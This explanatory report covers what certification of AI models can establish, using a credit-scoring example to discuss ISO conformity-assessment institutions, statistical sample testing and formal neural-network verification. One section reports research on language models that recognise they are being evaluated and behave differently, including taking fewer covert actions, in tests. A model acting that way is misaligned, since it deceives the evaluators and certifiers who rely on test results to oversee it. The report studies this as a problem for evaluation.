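# Certifying AI models for interpretability, regulatory compliance and resistance to tampering: what certification can and cannot establish

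## What a certificate for an AI model says, and who stands behind it

An AI model is certified when a body independent of the company that provides it states in writing that the model, or something connected with it, meets specified requirements. Certification is much older than AI. It developed around manufactured goods, to give a buyer in one country some reason to trust a cable or a pressure valve from another. *Delivering supply chain confidence*, a brochure from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), cites an OECD estimate that 80% of trade involves some testing, calibration, inspection or certification. Certifiers of AI use the same institutions and vocabulary, though these suit neural networks less well than manufactured goods.

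An imaginary lender uses a credit-scoring model to help decide on loan applications. The software company that built the model and sells it to lenders advertises it as "certified interpretable, compliant and tamper-resistant". The lender's compliance officer wants to know what that means.

### The model, the system and the company

Suppose the credit-scoring model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. Its inputs are figures about an applicant, such as income, debts and missed payments. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple functions to the next layer. The last layer outputs a single number, an estimate of the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The network may have millions of weights.

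A training algorithm sets the weights, not a programmer. Engineers start with arbitrary values and run the network on past loans whose outcomes they know, while the algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the network's estimates match the recorded outcomes fairly well. The engineers then test the network on loans not used in training to see whether its accuracy carries over to new applicants.

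*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) points out that this way of making software creates difficulties for a certifier. There are far too many possible inputs to test one by one. The network's behaviour depends on its training data, so mistakes in the data, or deliberate manipulation of them, can affect the weights. Faults are also hard to find because people cannot read the inner structure of most networks as they would read a program.

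The model is also only one part of the system the lender uses to decide on a loan. It produces a number, say 0.07. The rest of the system includes the application form, the database that supplies the payment history, the cut-off above which the lender refuses an applicant, and the loan officer's screen. With the same model weights, the lender would refuse this applicant at a cut-off of 5% but not at 10%. A company runs the system, and its staff approve new versions, answer complaints, and may or may not check the training data.

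A certificate can concern the model, the system or the company. ISO calls whatever an assessor examines the "object", and its possible objects include products, data, persons and whole organisations. Readers can't tell from the word "certified" in an advertisement which one the assessor examined.

### Declaration, customer audit and certification

Conformity assessment is the umbrella term. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020)) defines it as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The EU's AI Act uses the term in a similarly broad sense, so a provider's assessment of itself counts. The types of conformity assessment differ in who does the assessing.

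If the software company examines its own model and announces that the model meets a standard, ISO calls the result a declaration. It is still a declaration if the company hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. If the lender sends its own people to inspect the software company before buying, they are making a second-party assessment, because the lender has a user's interest in the outcome. ISO puts consumer groups and some regulators in the same category, and has no name for the statement they produce. Certification comes from a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the model.

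ISO calls the issuing of any such statement "attestation", but computer engineers use that word for a hardware-signed report of which code and model were running. ISO also notes that the assurance a statement of conformity conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". If the model turns out to lack the certified property, the lender's remedy depends on its contracts and on the law.

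### The chain of trust

A certificate is roughly as credible as the organisations behind it, and there are usually several. The first writes the standard, the document that sets out the requirements. For much of this field that is ISO, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), hence the label ISO/IEC. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. "ISO-certified" therefore means that some other body has judged that a company or product meets an ISO standard.

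A scheme describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and sets out how to check them, which the requirements alone do not specify. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of slides from an accreditor, describes a scheme as the complete operational framework, as opposed to just a standard. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft revision of the ISO/IEC 17067 guide to schemes, states that a scheme exists whenever anyone assesses conformity, even if nobody has written it down.

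The same draft describes an important trade-off for AI. Loose rules let a scheme cover many kinds of object, but two certifiers who follow them may do quite different work and issue similar-looking certificates. Detailed rules make the results comparable, but they also make the scheme narrow and slow to improve. European standards bodies are working on guidance for people who write AI schemes. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* describes the draft guidance as mapping assessment activities to the phases of an AI system's life.

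The certification body applies the scheme, decides whether the object passes and issues the certificate. Which rules bind the certifier depends on the object.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs certifiers of management systems, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities by which a company runs part of its work. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), training slides from another accreditor, such a certificate must name the client and its location, the standard and its edition, the scope, the certifier, the effective date and the expiry or recertification date. The client may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or otherwise suggest that the certifier has certified a product. So if the software company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system, it can advertise that fact, but it breaks the rules if it uses the certificate to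 call the model certified. The certifier must then act, with options ranging from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action.

Product certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17065 (ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012)), which also covers processes and services and treats software as a product. A certificate's scope identifies the product, the certification scheme and the standard the product is judged to meet, including that standard's publication date. The client must keep its claims within that scope. ISO confirmed the 2012 edition in 2024, but a successor is close, and the German standards institute published a final draft for comment in August 2026 (DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026)).

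ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A laboratory reports measurements, and a customer who also wants a pass or fail gets one only under a defined decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty, as PJLA explains. The laboratory's verdict applies only to the items it tested, while the certifier's statement can cover the entire object, including everything nobody tested (ISO makes both points in the draft on schemes). Somebody therefore has to judge whether it is safe to generalize from the sample to the whole. For valves, that means generalizing from the units in the laboratory to the units in the warehouse. Copies of a model can be identical, so for the credit-scoring model it means generalizing from the applications the laboratory tried to the applications the lender will receive.

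Above the certifier there may be an accreditation body, which examines whether the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not examine the model. India's accreditor, NABCB, has published the form it uses to review the documents of certifiers of AI management systems, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each requirement, the certifier notes which of its own documents meets it, and the accreditor's assessors mark yes or no and add comments. The certifier must be a legal entity that can answer for its decisions, have an enforceable contract with each client, carry insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' turnover, and not advise its clients. No single auditor needs experience in every area of AI, but the team as a whole must be competent in the client's field, such as fraud detection or medical imaging.

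Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass recognise each other's results across borders. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run this arrangement since 1 January 2026, replacing two older organisations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations and Strengthens Worldwide* (2026).

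ISO's *How to become a certification body* lets certifiers decide whether to seek accreditation, and ISO adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. A certifier can also own the scheme it uses. A certificate can therefore satisfy ISO's definition even if the certifier wrote the scheme and no accreditor has ever looked at its work. The compliance officer can look the certificate up in CertSearch, an international database, but ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* warns that it includes only accredited certificates. If the certificate is missing, it may be forged or the certifier may just be unaccredited, and the officer would need to ask the certifier to find out.

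### Five parts of a certificate

The claim in any certificate has five parts: the object certified, the property it is said to have, the evidence for that property, the conditions under which the claim holds and the period for which it is valid. Most of the questions the compliance officer needs to ask follow from these, and the ISO draft on schemes has advice on each.

A certificate should identify the certified object unambiguously. A type number is enough for a valve, but a model needs an identifier specific to one exact set of weights, because two versions with the same product name can score the same applicant differently.

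The draft distinguishes general requirements for the certified property, such as "safe to use", from detailed ones, and recommends results with limiting values and tolerances where possible. "Interpretable" is a general requirement. Two certifiers could check and agree on a detailed requirement such as "The explanation names the input that moved the score most in at least 95 of 100 refusals", though this may not be what an applicant means by an explanation.

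Certifiers rely on three kinds of evidence. A proof shows mathematically that a precisely defined property holds for every input within a stated range. A test runs the model on chosen cases and records the results. A review of documents and practice compares a company's records, procedures and staff interviews with what a standard requires. The three support very different conclusions, so unless the certifier states which kind they relied on, readers can't tell most of what the certificate means.

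Conditions are the circumstances assumed in the claim, such as the kind of loan, the range of incomes, the cut-off in the surrounding system, and what an attacker is able to do. They also include how much the provider may change the object before it needs a new assessment, and ISO recommends explicit rules for this.

A certificate may expire on a set date, or the certifier may keep it valid through surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks at intervals. One reason the draft gives for surveillance is that an object can change significantly over time, as a model can if its provider retrains it every quarter. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw a certificate early, so a copy on a website is weak evidence that the certificate is still valid.

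The advertisement for the credit-scoring model supplies none of this, for any of its three adjectives.

| Part | "Certified interpretable" | "Certified compliant" | "Certified tamper-resistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The network, or separate software that writes explanations for it? | The model, the lending system or the company? | The weights, or the server that holds them? |
| Property | Clear to whom, and how close to what the network computes? | With which law or standard, in which edition? | Against altered weights, further training or false input data? |
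| Evidence | Measurements, a trial with loan officers, or a reading of the manual? | Tests, or an audit of procedures? | A proof, or attacks that testers tried, and for how long? |
| Conditions | For every applicant, or for typical ones? | In which country and for which kind of loan? | Against an outsider, or an employee with full access? |
| Period | Until the next retraining? | Until the law changes? | Until someone publishes a new attack? |

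A model advertised as certified interpretable, compliant and tamper-resistant may not have one certificate that covers all three claims. An auditor may have certified the company's management system, a laboratory tried some attacks on one version of the model, the company scored its own explanations, and the marketing department then described all three properties as certified.

A usable statement that a model is interpretable would need more detail. It might specify that version 4.2, identified by a fingerprint of its weights, gives explanations that name the most influential input in at least 95 of 100 refusals. It might also state that a named laboratory tested this on 10,000 applications from 2025, and that the result applies to consumer loans in one country and is valid until June 2027 or until the weights change. A lender could check this claim and see that it does not cover mortgages.

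In October 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the association of the TÜV inspection companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI held a workshop on how far AI systems could be audited. In the resulting paper, Berghoff and colleagues proposed a "certification readiness matrix". Its rows are the phases of an AI system's life and its surroundings, and its columns are seven technical aspects, including security, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell gets a score from 0, for no auditability, to 10. The first scores were based on the writers' experience and intuition. Each cell reflected the best result from any of the ten workshop talks, so the matrix showed what was possible in at least one case rather than what was usual. Traceability and risk management scored highest because auditors could adapt their existing methods for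 checking documents and procedures. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work, and tamper resistance belongs mostly under security.

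## What testing a model on sample cases can show

A tester can try the credit-scoring model on a few thousand applications before the lender uses it on hundreds of thousands. Statisticians have standard methods for drawing conclusions about the rest from those results. The conclusions depend at least as much on how the tester chose the cases as on how well the model did on them.

A certifier needs to know a model's failure rate in testing and have a reason to expect a similar rate in real use. One wrong answer doesn't settle whether the model is good enough. A neural network will always get some inputs wrong, as Wiesbrock points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), and a user may be satisfied with one misclassification in 10,000.

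### From intended use to verdict

Testing starts with a description of the intended use, such as online applications for consumer loans of up to €20,000 in one country. The certifier and the provider also agree on what counts as a failure and how high the failure rate may be. They need to settle this before anyone sees results, or they could pick a threshold the model happens to meet.

The tester then draws applications at random from everything that fits the description. The provider freezes the model, and the tester records a fingerprint of the weights. The tester runs the model on every sampled case, counts the failures and compares the result with the threshold. Cryptographic methods can prove that a reported score came from those weights, but not that the tester chose sensible cases.

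Testers have to allow for luck when they compare a model's score with the required accuracy. Suppose the model must be right at least 90% of the time, and it gets 94 cases out of 100 right. A model with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. If the model gets 188 cases out of 200 right, which is also 94%, a 90% model would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of passing a model that falls short, so they would pass the model only on the second result.

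### A test with no failures

Suppose the property to certify is that a higher income never counts against an applicant. The tester takes an application, raises the income by 10%, changes nothing else and runs the model again. The model fails the test if its estimated risk of default goes up. The tester tries this on 3,000 applications and finds no failures.

If the model fails on an unknown share p of applications, one random application passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. When all n pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that result had a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

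When n is larger than about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3,000 clean applications support the claim "below 0.1%". To support "below one in a million", the tester would need about three million clean cases. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If the lender handles 200,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 applicants who would have got a worse score if they had earned more.

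Drug regulators require the same calculation when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, warns against reading "no events" as "no risk" and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters in the loan test too, because a tester who only raises incomes by 10% won't notice a model that penalises applicants when their income doubles.

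### A measured error rate

For most properties, a realistic test finds some failures. Suppose no more than 10% of the lender's decisions may be wrong, where a wrong decision means refusing someone who would have repaid or accepting someone who doesn't repay. The tester runs the model on 10,000 past loans with known outcomes, and 800 decisions (8%) are wrong.

The tester can use Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality to limit how far the true error rate could lie above the measured 8%. For n independent cases, the chance that the measured rate falls short of the true one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2n). With n = 10,000, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the tester can put the true error rate below 9.2% with 95% confidence, and the model passes.

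Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error rate is, so it's often looser than necessary. An exact calculation for 800 errors in 10,000 cases gives a limit of about 8.5%. The inequality is still useful because a certifier can use it to work out the required sample size before the test.

| Independent cases | Upper limit if none fail | Margin to add to a measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
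| 100 | 3% | 12.2 points |
| 400 | 0.75% | 6.1 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2 points |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.07 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, whereas halving the limit after a clean test takes only twice as many.

The shortage of cases is worse for subgroups. If 4% of the lender's customers are under 25, the 10,000 loans include about 400 from this group, and its margin is 6.1 points. If the model is wrong on 8% of these loans too, the tester can conclude only that the true rate is below 14.1%, and even the exact calculation gives an upper limit above the permitted 10%. In the income test, about 120 of the 3,000 applicants would be under 25, so a clean result supports only "below 2.5%" for them. Reducing the margin for under-25s to 1.2 points would take about 250,000 loans drawn at random. Deliberately drawing extra under-25s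 and reporting their result separately takes fewer loans, and it works as long as the tester corrects for the extra cases when calculating the overall rate.

### When the test cases differ from the real ones

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent random draws from the population on which the lender will use the model. If ten of the applications come from one person who kept trying different loan amounts, they are not independent and may provide little more information than one application would.

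Wiesbrock uses a system that tells dogs from cats to show how much the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy. The system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so accuracy on randomly taken photographs there would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but a larger sample with the same mix would have made them more confident in their figures without bringing those figures closer to 90.7%.

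The 10,000 past loans have a similar flaw. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so the sample contains nobody it refused. A new model might accept some of those people, but the test doesn't measure its error rate on them. The limit of 9.2% also doesn't apply to a recession if the loans date from years of low unemployment.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, draws a related distinction for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. It separates accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, because the benchmark's writers could have picked other questions. Two language models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population. A certificate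 needs to cover accuracy on the wider population, because a lender needs to know how the model performs on questions outside the test.

Benchmark scores measure accuracy only on questions similar to those in the benchmark, and real tasks may be quite different. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton researchers to a NIST draft, reports on 14 frontier models in over 500 benchmark runs. The researchers call their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than their benchmark scores suggest.

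### When the provider has seen the test

A test is also valid only if no information about its cases influenced the model. Developers can break this condition by accident. In one case, researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They split the images at random into a training set and a validation set, so the same patients appeared in both, and the network could rely on features of the patient instead of signs of the disease. When the researchers later kept each patient's images together, performance fell. The credit-scoring model would have the same problem if a customer's first loan was in the training data and the second was in the test.

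*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that the tester should draw the cases at random after the provider has finished training. No information about those cases should have reached the model beforehand, either through correlated training data or through the knowledge of the engineers who designed it. The paper rejects fixed official test sets for certification, however carefully assembled, because once passing is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about the cases will influence training.

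Fresh test cases can come from older loans, which avoids waiting years for new loans to mature. A lender that has never shared its records with the software company could supply them, provided the company didn't get the same data from another source, such as a credit bureau.

Some testers keep one set of cases secret instead. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out a voluntary programme that tests models on blind data in a closed environment, to reduce the risk that developers have trained on the test. Google DeepMind has piloted evaluations in cryptographically secure environments. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents these as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. Secrecy helps most on the first test, because a provider that learns the score gains some information about the cases, which it can use if it changes the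 model and returns for another test.

A provider that makes repeated attempts can pass by luck, even if each attempt uses fresh cases. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model that all fall just short of the requirement, and each has about a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the provider can then advertise that version. A certifier can guard against this by counting the attempts and dividing the 5% by that number, which is called the Bonferroni correction. A certifier that checks 20 subgroups at once and wants all 20 limits to hold needs the same correction, which would widen the margin for the 400 young borrowers from 6.1 to 8.7 points.

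### When someone chooses the inputs

Random sampling measures how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, but a fraudster can choose unusual ones. Suppose the credit-scoring model gives an excellent score to any application with one odd combination of income, debt and length of employment. If that combination occurs once in ten million honest applications, 3,000 random cases will almost certainly miss it. The 0.1% limit on the failure rate is still correct for honest applicants, but an applicant who knows the combination can use it every time.

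Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method of testing on random samples doesn't predict how a model will cope with adversarial inputs, because those usually don't come from the distribution that the tester samples. They add that chatbot users are hard to separate from attackers. A tester can sample typical opening questions and measure how often the answers are acceptable. But a user who dislikes an answer rephrases the question, which is a directed search for a particular output even if the user means no harm.

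### The TÜV Austria catalogue

One certification scheme is based on these sampling rules. TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, developed an audit catalogue for machine-learning models with Johannes Kepler University Linz and other academic partners. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduced the first version, which has a part with requirements and a part with instructions for auditors. The current catalogue also covers secure software development, ethics and data protection, but its core is a set of functional requirements based on what Nessler and colleagues call functional trustworthiness. This consists of a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a statistically valid test of those requirements on independent random samples.

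The definition of the application domain also has three parts. The first describes the intended use and how the data arise in practice. The second sets technical conditions for the inputs, which for the credit-scoring model might be an income confirmed by a payslip and a credit record no more than 30 days old. The third describes how to draw random cases, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

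The meaning of an accuracy score depends on how the tester draws the cases. Suppose a model inspects painted metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the tester draws a simple random sample, the model could score 80% while misjudging every red part. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means the model judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Either method can be right, but a buyer who sees only "80%" can't tell which one the tester used.

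A written definition leaves room for interpretation, and the catalogue relies on how an average informed user would understand it, much as courts ask how an average consumer would understand a label. Nessler and colleagues argue that nobody can write down a formal probability distribution for any realistic application, so a description in words must suffice. Wiesbrock is more optimistic and builds a formal model of the domain, using automatic train operation as his example. The model includes probabilities for weather conditions, track features and the like, and he draws test cases from it. This makes the assumptions explicit, but the test is only as representative as the probabilities someone entered. A lender is in a better position than a railway because it can draw test cases directly from its own application records.

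The minimum performance requirements come from the business case, the law and a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues stress that the developer of a trained model first decides what failure rate would be tolerable and then has to show that the model achieves it, whereas an engineer assessing the risks of a conventional machine takes a component's failure rate as given. The model passes only if the test gives significant evidence that it meets the requirement. When there are several requirements, the catalogue limits the risk of error across all of them together. The auditors qualitatively assess properties that can't be reduced to a number, such as how easily a user can intervene.

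Besides random sampling, the catalogue requires providers to define the abnormal situations that the system should detect and test the detector on samples from each. They must also consider how someone might manipulate the inputs, and try current attack algorithms on the model. Auditors have found test sets too small to support any confident conclusion, and systems meant for all of Europe that developers had trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

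Under this scheme, TÜV AUSTRIA certifies only supervised learning, according to its *Trusted AI* page. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, as the credit-scoring model does. In 2025 the scheme was not accredited, and it was separate from the third-party assessment that the AI Act requires for some systems. The 2021 paper promised a public requirements part and gave an email address for requests, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes the catalogue as inaccessible to the public. The lender's compliance officer would therefore have to ask for the exact requirements. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells the kind of testing that he and his co-authors want to make mandatory. The statistical argument doesn't depend on his employer, but the claim that such testing should come before every other safeguard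 deserves more scrutiny because of this commercial interest.

### Presence and absence

A test can show that a model has a capability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks a harmful behaviour. If a language model writes a program to break into a server, and the tester runs it and gets in, that shows the model can write such a program. This is true even if the tester needed 500 attempts and a peculiar prompt, and nobody has to show that the prompt was representative. A claim about reliability, such as "succeeds half the time", would need a proper sample.

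The claim that a model will not help anyone break into a server covers every prompt a user might write, in every conversation that might precede it. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 prompts and the model refuses them all. If the prompts are a random sample of what users send, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of harmful answers to those users, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million such requests a day could still give 100,000 harmful answers a day. If the testers wrote the prompts themselves, the limit applies only to prompts of the kind they write, and not to those of a more skilled attacker or to tricks published later.

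A certificate can state that testers found no harmful answers in 3,000 random requests, but no number of sample cases can support the claim that the model "does not produce harmful answers". A certifier can strengthen a negative finding by stating who attacked the model, with what tools and for how long, because failing to find something is better evidence when the search was good.

### Models that recognise a test

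The credit-scoring network computes the same score from the same figures, whether they come from a tester or a customer. Test prompts for a large language model often differ from real ones in wording or set-up, and the model may respond to the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work showing that frontier models, when asked, can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), this ability grows with model size.

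A model's recognition that it is being tested is a problem for a certifier only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Abdelnabi and Salem changed safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being tested, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding remarks about being tested to its written reasoning, or removing them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that such remarks have little effect on behaviour when models produce them unprompted. A certifier can't rely on the absence of such remarks either, because training may teach a model enough about evaluations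 to make it behave more safely in them without mentioning a test.

Test cases can also differ from real ones by containing clues that let the model recognise a test, which can bias the result in the provider's favour. Using recorded conversations with real users would remove many of these clues, but testers usually have to stage rare and dangerous situations. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

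## What mathematical proofs about a neural network can show

In the income test, 3,000 applications without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1%. A proof can show that the rate is zero for all applications within a stated range, including rare ones. The certifier has to write the property as a formula, and a computer has to be able to finish the proof. Computers usually can't do this for large models, and many of the properties people care about have no known satisfactory formula.

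### What a formal guarantee contains

A formal guarantee consists of a mathematical description of the network, a set of inputs, a property written as a formula, and a proof that the property holds for every input in the set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states the claim as ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)), which means that for every input x in the set X, the network's output f(x) has the property ψ.

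A verification program searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. If it finds one, the claim is false, and the provider has a specific failure to study. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the claim is true. If it runs out of time first, the claim remains undecided.

Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. They take one input that the network gets right and ask whether any change smaller than some limit ε alters the answer. For the credit-scoring model, local robustness could mean that no error of up to €50 in one applicant's stated income and debts turns an acceptance into a refusal. A proof would cover every such error for that applicant, but it would not apply to other applicants.

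The description of the network is usually an idealisation. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and two programs may round the same calculation differently. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) had to specify the software version and processor type to decide whether borderline counterexamples were real. A careful certificate would therefore name the software as well as the network.

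### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

The most successful verifiers calculate limits that the output can't exceed for any input in the set. For example, a toy network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two results, so its output is the absolute value of x, which is never more than 1. Suppose the certifier wants a proof that the output stays below 1.5.

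Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Here, each of the two neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method does not account for the two neurons never being active together.

A method called CROWN keeps each limit as a linear function of the original input. Both neurons are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. If a ReLU's input z can lie between l (below 0) and u (above 0), its output is never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here the lines are (x + 1)/2 for one neuron and (1 − x)/2 for the other. When CROWN adds them, x cancels and leaves 1, which proves the property.

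In a larger network, the straight lines leave gaps that add up. α-CROWN narrows them by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines. If the limits are still too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem and calculates new limits for each part. In the toy network, it could treat x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. In each half, one neuron is always 0, so even plain intervals give an upper limit of 1. α,β-CROWN combines these steps and handles thousands of parts in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

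Splitting eventually settles any such question about a ReLU network, but the number of parts can double with each neuron that needs a split. Fifty such neurons could produce 2^50 parts, about a million billion. Robustness verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so computer scientists don't expect to find a method that is fast on every such network.

Loose limits get much worse in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's limits with plain intervals to save memory, which moved the final limits by up to about 6 for a four-layer network and up to about 790 for a six-layer network of the same width. The limits were still correct, but a range that wide would rarely prove anything useful.

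### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids these calculations by changing how the lender uses the model. The lender makes many copies of an application and adds random noise to the inputs of each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the model on every copy and takes the majority answer. A small change to the application shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change many of the answers.

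Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how large a change the majority answer can withstand. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A under the noise, and every other answer has at most p_B, then the majority answer stays the same for any change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is a straight-line distance. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

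Whether a radius of 1.16 is large depends on the inputs. If the lender measures each input in standard deviations among its applicants, the answer stays the same when income alone changes by up to 1.16, or when income and debts each change by up to 0.82. For a colour image made of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, the same radius allows each number to change by only 0.003 if they all change by the same amount, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

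Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, so the certifier estimates them by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies of an application all get the same answer, the rule of three puts the combined probability of all other answers below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Putting 0.997 and 0.003 into the formula gives a radius of about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 2.0. Both certificates hold only with 95% confidence. A lender that certifies 1,000 applicants separately at that level should expect up to 50 of the radii to be too large. Certifiers can demand 99.9% confidence instead, but they must then accept a smaller radius or take more samples.

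Smoothing works on a network of any size or design, because the certifier never needs to see the weights. But the guarantee covers only the majority vote, so it doesn't apply if the lender runs the model just once per application to save money. Noise also hides real differences between applicants, so a larger σ can give a larger radius, but the model gets more cases wrong.

### The 2026 verification competition

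Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems in 2025. The July 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write it over two months.

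The overall figure hides large differences between networks.

| Network and task | Parameters | Set of inputs | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | Boxes around paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
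| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, image classification | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but did worse on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how hard a proof is. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more kinds of non-linear operation than VGG-16 does, and each kind needs its own enclosing lines or curves.

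Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for provability, but accuracy suffers. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer robust to changes of up to 2/255 for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35%. Each proof covers one of the 10,000 test images and small changes to it, so a claim about any other image still rests on sampling.

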